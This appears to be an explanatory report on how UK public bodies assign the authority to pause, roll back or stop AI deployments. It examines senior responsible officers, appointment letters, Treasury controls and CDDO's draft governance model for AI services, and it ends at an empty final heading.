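# The Senior Responsible Officer for Public Sector AI and the Authority to Pause or Stop a Deployment

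## What a senior responsible officer is, and what stopping an AI system means

A senior responsible officer (SRO) is the one named senior official in a UK public body who answers for a project or deployment, including its objectives, expected benefits, risks and governance (the boards, approvals and checks that keep it under control). The role comes from the management of government projects of every kind, from construction and military equipment to digital services, and was later adopted in AI guidance.

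Public bodies use AI to flag claims for possible fraud, help with medical diagnosis from images, copy details from application forms into case files and summarise meetings. These examples come from the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), advice for audit committees from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Such systems can repeat one error across thousands of cases, so somebody has to be able to switch them off. The senior responsible officer (SRO) is the natural candidate, because that official already answers for the results. But official guidance is less definite about the SRO's power to stop a system than about the duty to answer for it, and part of the difficulty is what "accountable", "project" and "stop" mean.

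### The role and its two names

Central government uses the term "senior responsible owner". Many councils, which call their staff officers, use "senior responsible officer" for the same job. Both are abbreviated to SRO. In surveillance law, however, a "senior responsible officer" has a different role, overseeing how a public authority authorises covert surveillance and access to communications data.

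Government has required its projects to have an SRO for more than two decades, according to the current guide to the role from Government Project Delivery, the civil service's project management function. The guide was first published in July 2019. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Clarifying the role of the senior responsible owner* (2019) said that new SROs sometimes found the requirements "bewildering" and did not always get enough time to lead their projects. The second version of the guide, the Authority's *The role of the senior responsible owner* (2023), began as an internal government trial. The guide was updated again in February 2026, mainly to reflect current policy and remove the Authority's name, according to the version history on the UK Government's *Role of the senior responsible owner* (2019). Government Project Delivery has since sorted SROs into tiers with different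 rules on appointment and accreditation, but says "the role of the SRO itself is unchanged".

In practice the SRO chairs the project board, owns the business case (the written justification for the project) and is the main owner of the project's risks. The SRO normally holds a leadership post in the part of the organisation that will receive the result, and must be a public employee rather than a contractor. One person may be SRO for several projects.

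Several other people have a say in an AI deployment:

- The accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary or chief executive of a central government body, answers to Parliament for its use of public money.
- Ministers set policy and take the final decision on any issue in their department. In a council, elected councillors hold the political authority.
- The project director or project manager runs the project day to day and answers to the SRO.
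- The service owner runs the live service day to day.
- The data protection officer advises on data protection law and reviews the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the law requires before high-risk processing of personal data.
- The IT security lead examines the system's technical security, including who can reach its data and what happens after a breach.

Officials are responsible for implementation and ministers for policy. Under the UK Government's *GOV.UK One Login programme SRO appointment letter* (2025), for instance, parliamentary committees can question the SRO about implementation, while the minister accounts for policy decisions. Switching off an AI system could count as either. Taking a faulty tool out of use looks like implementation, but if the tool was the means of delivering a ministerial promise, removing it also changes policy.

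### Accountable and responsible

British project guidance distinguishes between being accountable and being responsible. Under the definition that Government Project Delivery uses, an accountable person must "justify actions or decisions to a person or body with greater authority", which has formally assigned the accountability. Only one person can be accountable for a given matter, and that person cannot delegate the accountability. Two people who formally share one job count as one person. A responsible person has "some control over or care for an action", or a duty to do something as part of a wider job. Several people can share a responsibility, and each must answer to someone who is accountable.

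Suppose a council uses AI to sort requests for housing repairs by urgency. A data scientist may be responsible for testing the system and a housing manager for acting on its output. If the system puts gas leaks at the bottom of the list, the SRO has to explain the failure to the chief executive, even though someone else made the technical mistake.

The guide also attaches a power to this duty, stating that an SRO's accountability for the activities and decisions of a project "includes yes and no authority and veto powers". Government Project Delivery's profile of the role describes the SRO as taking "ultimate authority and accountability" for delivery. These statements are the best official support for the idea that an SRO can halt an AI system. However, the authority covers the project, and departments can restrict what an SRO may decide, normally in the appointment letter. The guide's own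 example of stopping is a project that has become redundant because the original reason for it has gone or changed, which can happen without anyone being harmed and before any system goes live.

Outside project management, people use "accountable" more loosely. *How to apply AI governance in a public sector organisation*, a guide by Invotra, which sells AI software to public bodies, makes the SRO accountable for the deployment, the service lead for the service's outcomes and the approving officer for each AI output they approve. *Governance and accountability in AI*, guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, describes data protection officers as accountable for the governance of an AI system and for managing its data protection risk. These statements can all be true because Government Project Delivery allows one person's accountability to sit above another's. Unless somebody has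 written that hierarchy down, two officials looking at the same failure could each believe that the decision belongs to the other.

### A project ends and a deployment runs on

A project is a temporary arrangement for producing something. A deployment is the continuing use of what the project produced, and it may last for years after the project team disbands. Ending one does not end the other. A department can cancel a project that would have expanded an AI tool while staff keep using the pilot version, or it can close a project as a success and leave the tool running.

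Government Project Delivery ties the SRO role to the project. After the project closes, the SRO still answers for decisions taken during it, but responsibility for achieving the benefits may pass to others. In teams that build software in short cycles, the same person may be both SRO and service owner, though the guide warns against confusing the two jobs even then. If an AI system starts to fail two years after its project closed, its former SRO may have moved on, and it will not be obvious that the veto that came with the project has passed to the service owner.

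The National Audit Office counts "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls of testing AI. Such a pilot skips the go-live decision, when someone decides whether to let the system work on real cases, so nobody gets the chance to refuse. The Office suggests that audit committees ask how an organisation will decide to "stop, scale or redesign" a pilot, and on what evidence.

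### Four ways to halt an AI system

"Stopping" an AI system can mean any of four acts, and an official who can order one of them may lack the authority to order another.

Refusing launch keeps the system away from real cases. The service carries on as before, so the losses are the money already spent and the benefits the system would have brought. The Government Digital Service held back a wider launch of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's website. The team describes a controlled test with hundreds of people in a 2024 case study in the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the government's general guidance on AI for public bodies (UK Government, 2025). Although nearly 70% of users found the chatbot's responses useful, its answers were only 80% accurate and it sometimes invented information. The team concluded that accuracy had to improve before the chatbot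 was deployed on the site.

A pause takes a live system out of use temporarily and sets conditions for its return. Cases keep arriving while the system is off, so staff have to handle them by hand or an older process has to take over. This fallback has to exist before the pause.

Rolling back means replacing the current version of an AI system with an earlier one. The system keeps running, so a rollback is less disruptive than a pause but also a weaker remedy. It suits a fault introduced by an update. It does little about model drift, the growing mismatch between the conditions in which a system operates and those when it was trained, because the earlier version was usually trained on data at least as old. It also does not remove a bias that every version shares.

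Stopping an AI system means ending its use permanently. The UK Government expects public bodies to know how to close a system down securely and to document its retirement as well as the earlier stages of its life. A public body may stop a system after serious harm, or simply because the system is no longer useful.

The SRO's authority to say no applies most directly to refusing a launch, because that decision falls within the project. A rollback is partly a technical matter, and the Playbook advises teams to agree in advance who may change the model's code. The SRO's authority is harder to apply to pausing or stopping a live service, because the project may have closed by then.

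### What the AI guidance provides

The UK Government's Playbook, published in February 2025, contains two recommendations on appointing SROs for AI. Its advice on accountability is that public bodies should nominate an SRO "who will be accountable for the use of AI in a specific project". Its advice on how people can challenge an AI system and obtain redress is that public bodies should nominate "one or more SROs" to monitor reports of risk or harm and make adequate changes throughout the system's life. This second task continues after the project ends. The plural fits poorly with the rule that only one person can be accountable, unless each SRO is responsible for a different system or the Government means a responsibility that several people can share.

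The same list of recommendations covers halting. Public bodies should make contingency plans to maintain essential services in case they find an unacceptable risk and have to stop using an AI system "temporarily or permanently". They must also have a way to change or decommission a system that causes unacceptable harm, and must consider ending a project if its potential harm is too great. The Government does not say in any of these passages who gives the order to halt. An SRO responsible for making "adequate changes" could reasonably take that to include a pause. A service owner could also claim this authority, as could an AI governance board, which provides oversight and strategic guidance under the Playbook.

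Newer guidance leaves open whether an SRO can halt a live system. The government launched an online AI Knowledge Hub in May 2025, according to the UK Government's *Guidance for AI adoption*. The Hub's page *AI governance* updates the Playbook and keeps its advice that teams should be able to withdraw a release and go back to an earlier version, but it does not mention SROs. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, comes closer by making SROs the "primary risk owners" of their projects and calling for accountable people to have the authority and technical knowledge to make necessary changes. It also says that where the risk of harm is high, the right choice may be not to use the system. Its description of the SRO's role covers business need, stakeholders and continuing viability, but not halting a live system.

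The clearest statement of the power comes from a supplier, Invotra, which sells Arto, a platform on which public bodies run AI workflows. Its guide gives the senior responsible officer "authority to pause or stop the deployment" if governance requirements are not met. The same officer signs off the accountability structure, the written record of who decides, who checks and who can halt. The guide's checklist for that record treats the identity of the officer and the authority to pause or stop as separate questions, so an organisation could give the power to someone else. The power is also narrower than a general veto, because a system could have its data protection impact assessment, audit trail and human approvals all in order and still give people bad advice. A software company cannot confer authority on a council's staff, so an officer who wants to rely on Invotra's wording needs to find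 the same power in the council's own rules or in the terms of their appointment.

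## Where the authority to stop comes from, and who can overrule it

In central government, an SRO's authority comes from the accounting officer, who delegates some decisions to the SRO, usually in an appointment letter. The SRO's powers over a failing AI system therefore depend more on that letter than on the general guidance. Under each of six letters that four departments issued between 2021 and 2026, the SRO may recommend a pause, but someone else decides whether to order it.

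### From the accounting officer to the project director

The Treasury sets each department's delegated authority limits, the amounts the department can commit without asking the Treasury first. Within those limits the accounting officer decides, or lets others decide. Many projects also have a sponsoring body between the accounting officer and the SRO, which can be one senior official or a board. It oversees the project, directs the SRO and takes any decision above the SRO's own limits.

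The project director works under the SRO, and Government Project Delivery advises that the director's appointment letter should also cover decision powers and limits. The director sets the project's "stop / go" decision points, so an SRO who wants a real chance to refuse an AI system needs to check early that the plan includes one.

The SRO guide from Government Project Delivery treats stopping a project as the SRO's decision in one situation, when the project has become redundant. The SRO then "should consider whether to take the decision to stop the project". The guide's glossary defines termination more widely, to include closing a project early because its risks "have become unacceptably high", which would cover an AI project that turned out to be dangerous. But the guide also lists terminating projects among the decisions made by portfolio boards (which manage a department's projects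 as a group) and sponsoring bodies.

The appointment letter is supposed to specify who decides. Departments can cap what an SRO may spend or how far a deadline may slip, and the Treasury and the Cabinet Office can add further controls. SROs therefore need to know the "extent and limit of authority to act", agree it with the accounting officer (and with ministers where appropriate) and have it recorded in the letter. They can raise concerns with the accounting officer before signing, which is the best time to ask for the power to pause a deployment.

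The Scottish Government's service manual is more direct. Its page *Senior Responsible Owner* lists "taking the decision to stop the project if necessary" among the SRO's duties. Every Scottish SRO must also sign a formal letter that sets out their decision powers and delegated authority. In UK departments, whether an SRO gets a letter depends on the class of the project.

### Three classes of SRO

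Since 1 April 2026, UK departments and their arm's length bodies have sorted SROs into three classes, under Government Project Delivery's policy note *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026). The top class covers projects in the Government Major Projects Portfolio (GMPP), the list of the government's largest and most complex projects. The second covers departmental major projects, which need Treasury approval but are not on that list. The third covers everything else.

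| Class | Who appoints the SRO | Personally accountable to Parliament? | Appointment letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMPP project | The accounting officer and the Government Head of Project Delivery, jointly | Yes | Required and published |
| Departmental major project | The accounting officer | Yes | Expected, and published if issued since 1 April 2026 |
| Any other project | The department, normally by or on behalf of the accounting officer | No; accountable within the department, typically to a director general or at portfolio level | Optional |

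SROs who are personally accountable to Parliament answer to select committees in person. The publication rule for departmental major projects comes from a separate note, Government Project Delivery's *GPD-PN 04/26* (2026). The note followed a decision by ministers that the SROs of these projects should remain personally accountable to Parliament.

The criteria for the classes are mostly financial. Under HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026), a project in the Government Major Projects Portfolio (GMPP) must normally have a whole-life cost above £1 billion, deliver a top government priority and stand to benefit substantially from central help. A tool that summarises meetings or flags suspicious benefit claims would cost far less than that. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which oversees major projects, has also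 cut the portfolio from over 200 projects to 81, according to its *Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2026).

Such a tool would probably not belong in the middle class either. A project needs Treasury approval if its whole-life costs exceed one of the department's delegated limits. These limits vary, but the Cabinet Office's was £15 million when it appointed an SRO for its programme to reform security vetting (Cabinet Office, 2021). Many AI tools cost far less. The typical AI tool therefore belongs in the last class, where its SRO may have no letter, no published statement of powers and no personal accountability to Parliament.

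Cost is a poor guide to how much harm an AI system can do. A model that scores every claim for a benefit might be cheap to build and still affect hundreds of thousands of people, yet its SRO could have less written authority than the SRO of an expensive office move.

Two things can move an AI tool into a higher class. One is the rule that the Treasury must approve any proposal that is "novel, contentious, or could cause repercussions elsewhere in the public sector", whatever it costs. The Treasury has the final say on whether a proposal qualifies, and it sent accounting officers new guidance on interpreting those words with its *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026). A department buying another meeting summariser like those it already uses probably would not need this approval. A department that wanted AI to help decide who receives a benefit might well need it, and its SRO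 would then be accountable to Parliament.

A tool may also be one part of a much larger programme. The SRO is then senior and has a published letter, but the letter is about the programme as a whole.

### What the appointment letters allow

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is reforming health and disability benefits through a GMPP programme that is exploring greater automation. *Health Transformation Programme* (Schofield and Singh, 2026) authorises the programme's SRO to approve spending of up to £1 million and to reschedule milestones if the delay does not affect later key milestones. However, the SRO may only "recommend" that the programme board pause or terminate the programme.

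The same department's programme to modernise services for about 20 million people has a similar letter. *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Service Modernisation Programme* (Schofield and Singh, 2026) raises the spending limit to £5 million, but the SRO can still only recommend a halt, this time to two boards. The department's chief digital and information officer, rather than the SRO, is accountable for designing the department's "Strategic Reference Architecture" and planning its deployment, even though the programme's business case includes it. An SRO in that position could be accountable for benefits that depend on a system whose deployment someone else controls.

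An SRO's recommendation to pause may carry more weight than it seems to, because SROs normally chair their own programme boards. An SRO with the board's confidence would probably get the pause. But the board has to meet first, and its other members may represent parts of the department that want to keep the system running.

At HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the SRO has even less authority. Unity is a departmental major project to build shared human resources, finance and procurement services for three departments. *Appointment as senior responsible owner for the Unity programme* (Marks, 2026) allows the SRO to recommend a pause or termination to the accounting officer and HMRC's executive committee, where appropriate alongside the chief people officer. The SRO also has no spending limit of their own, and the programme director or the chief people officer authorises financial delegation. Under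 the general guidance, the programme director gets authority from the SRO, but here the SRO may depend on the programme director for financial authority. The letter is dated 28 July 2026, more than three months after the appointment took effect, although under the policy note departments should have letters in place as soon as they identify the SRO.

The older letters gave SROs no more authority to pause a programme. The Cabinet Office's SRO for vetting could approve £100,000 per spending request and had to recommend any pause to the programme board and others. *Optimus programme* (Hayes and Smallwood, 2022) required the SRO of a reorganisation of digital staff at the Home Office to recommend any pause to the chief digital officer and the finance and investment committee. The Home Office's border and immigration programme had two SROs, each "first among equals" for different parts of the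 work. *Future Borders and Immigration System (FBIS) (Digitise) programme* (Rycroft and Smallwood, 2022) gave the one in charge of digitising the border the same power to recommend a pause.

None of these is an AI project as such, so the letters are evidence of how departments delegate in general. They conflict with the veto that the SRO guide describes, but the guide also lets departments limit an SRO's authority, and these departments limited their SROs' authority to halt a project.

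All six letters deal with pausing or terminating a programme, but an SRO may not need that power to keep an AI system from going live. The Health Transformation Programme's letter lets its SRO postpone a launch that is a milestone without anyone else's approval, as long as no later key milestone slips. Withdrawing a tool that is already in use is harder, because the department's investment committee has to authorise any change of scope that affects the benefits, and removing a tool that the business case counts on for savings could be such a change.

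For the last class of project, Government Project Delivery provides a template letter that departments can tailor to set out decision rights and limits of authority. A department could use it to let the SRO of an AI tool suspend live use at once and inform the sponsoring body afterwards. Departments do not have to publish these letters, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether any department has done this.

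An SRO also needs enough time on the job to notice that something is wrong. SROs of GMPP projects are full-time by default, and must normally spend at least half their time on the project until the department approves the full business case. Both DWP roles are full-time, whereas the Home Office expected the joint SRO for digitising the border to spend about 40% of his time on it. SROs outside the GMPP have no minimum, only a general rule that they must be able to give the project the time it needs. Someone who takes on several small AI tools alongside a main job could formally comply with that rule and still see very little of any of them.

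### Who can overrule a halt, or order one

Anyone above the SRO in the chain can order a halt that the SRO does not want, or refuse one that the SRO wants. The sponsoring body can do either, because it directs the SRO and makes decisions that exceed the SRO's limits. A department may slow one project to free staff or money for another. The Treasury can stop a project that needs its approval, because spending without that approval is irregular, meaning it lacks proper authority.

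Ministers have the final say, and they can also be involved before the SRO decides. Under both Home Office letters, key decisions on major projects, and on anything novel or contentious, must go to the permanent secretary and ministers as appropriate. An SRO who wanted to pause a politically sensitive AI system would probably have to seek approval first.

The accounting officer has a form of resistance that the SRO lacks. Accounting officers must be able to show that spending meets four standards:

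- Regularity: the spending complies with the law and with the authority delegated to the department.
- Propriety: it meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects.
- Value for money: the benefits justify the cost.
- Feasibility: the organisation is capable of delivering the proposal.

Suppose an AI tool wrongly flags many honest claimants as possible fraudsters. The SRO wants to pause it, but the minister wants to keep it running. The SRO has to tell the accounting officer about any significant problem under the four standards. The accounting officer then judges whether continued spending on the tool would meet them. The spending fails on value for money if correcting the tool's errors takes staff more time than the tool saves, and on regularity if the tool discriminates unlawfully.

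If the accounting officer concludes that the spending fails a standard and the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer asks for a written direction. Once it is given, the accounting officer must carry it out, and the minister takes responsibility for that use of public money. In Northern Ireland, the Department of Finance's "acid test" is whether the accounting officer could justify the activity if asked to defend it. The department has published directions since April 2021, except where a matter must stay confidential. Publication is much of the deterrent, because a minister may hesitate to publicly order officials to keep using a tool they have advised against.

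Directions have two weaknesses as a protection against harmful AI. First, they deal with the use of public money, so a tool that is lawful, cheap and accurate on average could pass all four tests even though it treats a small group badly. The minister could then insist on keeping it without signing a direction. Second, only the accounting officer can ask for a direction, so the SRO cannot start the process if the accounting officer sides with the minister or never hears that a director general has turned down the pause.

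### What an overruled SRO can do

An SRO who loses the argument can escalate it. Hayes and Smallwood expected the Optimus SRO to "challenge senior officers and Ministers when appropriate and escalate quickly". They also said that if a minister intervened to change the programme in a way that affected its cost or timing, a select committee could later ask the SRO to explain, and the SRO would be able to disclose the advice they had given.

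The right to disclose advice could matter greatly to an SRO who had warned against keeping an AI system on. But the letter's example is an intervention that changes cost or timing, which an order to leave a faulty tool running may not do. The example also does not mention advice that another official rejected. The 2026 letters omit the passage and refer SROs to the Osmotherly Rules, the civil service's guidance on giving evidence to select committees.

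SROs in the last class are in a weaker position because they are not personally accountable to Parliament. They can take the matter to their director general or portfolio board, and beyond that they depend on the department's ordinary routes for raising concerns. Most SROs of AI tools are probably in this class.

An SRO can also ask to leave the role. According to the Home Office letters, the department and the central projects authority would not typically refuse, though they might set conditions for the handover. Resigning protects the official from answering for a system they think is unsafe, but it does not stop the system.

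### What happens to the power at handover

An SRO's appointment usually ends when the programme closes, which may be soon after an AI system comes into full use. HMRC plans to finish delivering Unity, decommission the old systems and close the programme in 2028. If an AI project followed the same plan, the department would lose the official appointed to recommend a halt at about the time it switched off the old system it could have gone back to.

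Official guidance on this handover is mainly about benefits. The SRO must ensure that someone will own each benefit after closure, and the appointment letter should describe the SRO's relationship with the "business owner", the manager who takes over what the project produced. In Scotland the SRO must transfer accountability to a suitable business owner when the service goes live. Neither government, in its guidance on the SRO role, tells the SRO to hand over the power to stop a deployment. A business owner who already runs the service may have that power through their ordinary job. If not, the power lapses when the project closes, unless somebody has written it into the new owner's terms.

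A newer governance model for AI services, set out in the Central Digital and Data Office's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), keeps the SRO, who is accountable for the decision to go live and for re-certification, the repeated check on whether a live system is still fit to use. The service owner is accountable for monitoring and incidents. One of the model's principles is that a named person can pause, disable or roll back any AI component in live use, but it does not specify whether that person is the SRO or the service owner. Given these duties, an urgent pause would seem to fall to the service owner. The SRO does decide on the restart in one case: if a supplier changes the AI model behind a service in the highest risk tier, the service halts until the SRO signs it off.

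The model also treats a gap between SROs as a risk in itself, so a change of SRO with no handover within ten working days triggers a pause. This would deal with much of the problem, but CDDO labels the part of its website that hosts the model as work in progress and subject to change. The appointment letters, which do bind SROs, still tie the role to the life of the programme.

### Defence, councils, the NHS and police

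The Ministry of Defence has gone further than civilian departments in making a halt compulsory. Its 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), uses "must" for compulsory requirements. If an AI system is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, its development or deployment must be "halted in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must also take it out of use until someone "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it.

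The directive sets out who approves ethical risks, but not who can order a halt. The most serious risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, or in exceptional cases to ministers, while moderate and minor ones stay within the part of the ministry that runs the project. It would make sense for the same people to review a halted system, but the directive does not state this.

Each main part of the ministry must also appoint a responsible AI senior officer (RAISO), and according to the MOD they have all now nominated one. The RAISO makes sure proper checks on the ethical use of AI are in place across the organisation. The SRO of a medium- or high-risk AI project must tell the RAISO about it, so the RAISO works alongside the SRO rather than replacing them. The directive gives the RAISO no explicit power to halt a project.

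Defence has the better rule on handover. When an AI system moves from one organisation to another, for example from development into operational use, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has properly established who is accountable. The new RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the system. A civilian department could copy this by requiring the business owner to accept the AI system's risks, and the power to halt it, in writing before the SRO leaves. The MOD admits that the directive is in many ways an "aiming point", with many of the supporting tools still in development when it came out.

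Councils do not have accounting officers as central government does. A council SRO's authority comes from the council's own scheme for delegating decisions to officers, normally under the chief executive. Councils in England must also have a monitoring officer, who has to report any proposal or decision that would break the law. The council cannot then act on it until it has considered the report. This duty is a strong check on unlawful AI systems but does little about lawful systems that perform badly.

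In the NHS, an organisation that introduces clinical software needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the assessment of risks to patients. The organisation's senior management still decides whether to deploy the software. The chain of authority is shortest in police forces in England and Wales, where the chief constable has direction and control of the force by law and can withdraw an AI tool from operational use. The elected commissioner or mayor who holds the chief constable to account cannot order the force to keep using it.

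## Signing off who is accountable before an AI system goes live

A public body can settle much of the uncertainty about who may halt an AI system by writing down the answer before launch. The SRO then signs both the accountability structure and the go-live decision. In the first, the SRO confirms that each job around the system has a named person who has accepted it and is able to do it. In the second, the SRO confirms that the evidence is good enough to let the system work on real cases. Either can be sound without the other, since a system may be well tested but have nobody watching it at weekends, or be closely watched but inaccurate.

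### The accountability structure as a document

For a council tool that ranks requests for housing repairs by urgency, the core of the document might look like this:

| Question | Possible answer | Risk if nobody is named |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the outputs? | The repairs supervisor on shift | Staff assume that someone else has checked the ranking |
| Who reads the logs? | A data analyst, every week | The logs show urgent jobs slipping down the list, but nobody looks |
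| Who hears about a failure? | The service owner at once and the SRO the same day | Tenants' complaints stay with the call centre |
| Who can halt the tool? | The service owner or a named deputy | Staff search for someone senior while the tool keeps running |

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on GOV.UK in September, has a much longer list of questions. They cover whether one individual is ultimately accountable for the AI system and its outputs, who looks after the data, the choice of model, deployment and monitoring, and how those people report to that individual. They also cover whether the people managing the risks have enough authority, staff and money. But none of the toolkit's accountability questions is about who can switch the system off, so a team could answer them all without deciding who has that power.

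Signing off does not give an SRO authority they do not already have. Appointment letters from four central departments allowed SROs only to recommend a pause. If an SRO with such a letter writes "the service owner can halt the tool", they may be promising a power that only the programme board or the accounting officer can grant, so one of those two should also approve that line.

### The reference operating model is not binding

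The most detailed official attempt to organise all this is the UK Public Sector Reference Operating Model, CDDO's governance model for AI services, which came out as version 1.0 in May 2026. It is not binding. The CDDO page that links to it, *AI Technology Enablement*, is marked as an alpha version that is not an official GOV.UK page and is only for use in developing content for future publication.

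The model's wording is much stronger. It includes "mandatory commitments" for every public sector AI service and rules that departments "may not" redefine. Anyone who opened the model without first seeing the notice could mistake it for settled policy. A department could make the model binding on its own staff by adopting it. Until then, the department's existing rules come first, as they do even over approved guidance. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*, which lists such guidance, directs civil servants to their own department's guidance first.

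It is also unclear who will finish the model. CDDO credits part of it to a strategy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government was disbanding by July 2026 (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). The model uses the nine risk categories of the AI Risk Management Toolkit, which is now published guidance, though the government offers it only as a "starting point".

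### Four phases from pilot to live

The model divides the life of an AI service into four phases. Each ends in a recorded decision.

| Phase | Question to settle | Examples of evidence | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Is this a valid use of AI, and what are the risks? | Prototype results, a first list of risks, a comparison with doing the job without AI | Prepare for managed beta, change direction or stop |
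| Managed beta | Is it safe for a few users under controlled conditions? | Tests on realistic cases, a DPIA, a plan for rolling back | Go on to beta, fix problems or pause |
| Beta | Is it safe with real users? | A rehearsed rollback, an incident plan, a plan to monitor effects on different groups | Prepare for live, fix problems or pause |
| Live | Will it stay safe at full scale, even if the AI degrades or changes? | Live dashboards, on-call staff, arrangements in case the supplier fails | Go live, go live in a limited way, delay or reassess |

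CDDO warns teams not to treat a successful pilot as proof that a service is ready to go live. A service that follows the model must pass three more decisions before going live, which directly addresses the National Audit Office's worry about pilots that drift into live use.

"Stop" is an option only at the end of the pilot. An SRO who concludes at the final decision that a system should never go live can choose only to delay or reassess it. In practice an SRO could still write in a refusal, but a department adopting the model would do better to add "stop" to every phase. Serious problems often appear only when real people start using a system, and by then the department has spent more money and has more reason to carry on.

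### Four tiers of risk

CDDO also sorts AI services into four tiers, from R1 to R4, which determine how much checking each service needs.

| Tier | Typical uses | Checks | Who provides accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Searching material with no personal data, low-stakes summaries | Basic tests, light privacy and security checks | Product owner |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | Wider tests, a check for bias, some attempts to make the system misbehave | Named SRO |
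| R3, high | Sorting benefit claims, prioritising cases | Formal validation, expert panels, thorough attempts to make the system misbehave | Assurance board |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, services for vulnerable people | Independent assurance, an external audit | Board, with the minister kept aware |

These tiers depend on possible harm rather than cost, so even a cheap model that sorts benefit claims would be in R3 at least.

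The weak point is who chooses the tier. CDDO makes the service owner accountable for that choice, while technical and safety staff do the work and lawyers and the data protection officer advise. The SRO has no part in it, even though the tier can determine whether the departmental board sees the system, because some common uses in R1 and R2 can go ahead without their own board review. A service owner under pressure to launch might describe a tool that ranks claims as one that merely "supports" staff, and put it in R2. An SRO who signs the go-live decision without questioning the tier could approve a system that has had the wrong tests.

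### Seven commitments and the evidence pack

Whatever its tier, a service has to meet seven commitments before it counts as a deployment:

1. It has a named SRO and a recorded risk tier.
2. The team has completed a DPIA and an equality impact assessment, which examines the effects on people with different protected characteristics, such as race or disability.
3. For R2 and above, the department has published a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the government's format for describing the algorithmic tools it uses.
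4. People can override the AI, appeal against its results and switch it off, and the team has tested these routes and given each an owner.
5. Staff monitor the live system against thresholds set in advance.
6. Tests show that the service works for people with disabilities, different accents and dialects, or little confidence online.
7. The team keeps its evidence in one place, together with a log of its decisions.

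A system that falls short is an experiment and has to stay in a controlled environment. This rule is more useful to an SRO who wants to refuse a launch than a general veto, because the SRO can raise a factual objection, for example "Nobody has tested the off switch", which the service owner cannot easily dismiss as excessive caution.

The model is inconsistent about which tiers some of these commitments apply to. The first commitment requires a named SRO for every service, but the summary of controls lists only a product owner for R1. The summary also introduces DPIAs only at R2, and equality impact assessments and ATRS records only at R3. Following the commitments is safer because CDDO presents them as a minimum.

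The seventh commitment refers to the evidence pack, for which CDDO provides eight templates. They include a short account of the service, a description of the AI model, a log of the decisions at each phase and a form for incidents. Another lists each claim the team makes about the service, where the evidence is and who owns it. The pack should not depend on one person's memory, which matters most when an SRO leaves and a successor has to decide whether the original approval still holds.

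The SRO needs more than test results before signing. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) separates testing, which produces evidence, from evaluation, which interprets that evidence in context, and from assurance, which gives people confidence that the system is ready. A test might find that a tool sorts 93% of claims correctly. The SRO would also need an evaluation to establish whether the errors in the other 7% mostly cause harmless delays or mostly result in people being wrongly refused money.

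### Who is accountable for what

CDDO's table of roles gives each area of work one accountable person.

| Area | Accountable | Does the work | Advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | Service owner | Principal technologist, safety lead | Lawyers, data protection officer |
| Evaluation plan | Principal technologist | Engineers, data scientists, testers | Subject experts, user researchers |
| Origin of the data | AI or data lead | Engineers, data scientists | Subject experts, user researchers |
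| Attempts to make the system misbehave | Safety lead | Security staff, specialist testers | Service owner, lawyers |
| DPIA and equality impact assessment | Data protection officer | Service owner, lawyers | Senior information risk owner, user researchers |
| Go-live decision | SRO | Service owner | Assurance board |
| Monitoring and incidents | Service owner | On-call engineers | Safety lead, communications staff |
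| Re-certification | SRO | Principal technologist | Assurance board |

The table does not fully settle who decides on launch, because elsewhere in the model the departmental assurance board "approves go-live" and must sign off anything in R3 or R4. An SRO could therefore be accountable for a launch that the board has blocked, or could advise the board rather than be advised by it. One workable reading is that both must agree, so either can prevent a launch. A department that intends this should write it down, because otherwise the SRO and the board may each approve a launch on the assumption that the other has checked it.

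Once the service is live, the SRO's only formal role is to re-certify it, every quarter for the riskiest services, so stopping it at short notice is up to the service owner. This is sensible because if the repairs tool starts putting gas leaks at the bottom of the list on a Friday evening, the service owner and the on-call engineers are much more likely to notice than the SRO, and they know how to turn it off.

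But accountability for incidents does not necessarily include permission to halt the service. Switching off a tool that thousands of people rely on has political and financial consequences, so a cautious service owner might wait for the SRO's approval. The SRO may also hear about the problem late. CDDO wants departments to report the most serious incidents within 24 hours to the senior information risk owner, the data protection officer and the AI governance board. It does not list the SRO, who is covered only by a general instruction to inform everyone.

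A line in the accountability structure could fix both problems. It might let the service owner, who is closest to the failure, halt the system immediately without asking, but require them to tell the SRO within an hour. Only the SRO, who approved the launch, could then approve a restart.

### The data protection officer cannot own the DPIA

CDDO's table conflicts with data protection law on one point. It makes the data protection officer accountable for the DPIA, but the law puts that duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must ask the officer for advice, and the officer monitors the assessment. The ICO also uses "accountable" loosely, but neither its wording nor the table can move the legal duty from the organisation to an employee.

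The data protection officer is supposed to be an independent check on the organisation, but one who owned the DPIA would be checking their own work. An SRO might also treat the DPIA as somebody else's responsibility and sign off the launch without reading it. The table would be closer to the law if the SRO or the service owner answered for the DPIA within the organisation and the data protection officer moved to the advisory column. There is even less reason for the data protection officer to own the equality impact assessment, since it deals with discrimination rather than personal data.

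CDDO's deadline for the DPIA can also fall later than the legal one. CDDO requires both assessments before "any real user touches the service", and lists the DPIA among the evidence for managed beta. The law requires a DPIA before high-risk processing of personal data begins, whether or not the service has users. A pilot that tested a model on thousands of old benefit claims could therefore need a DPIA before it started.

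### What independent reviewers can and cannot do

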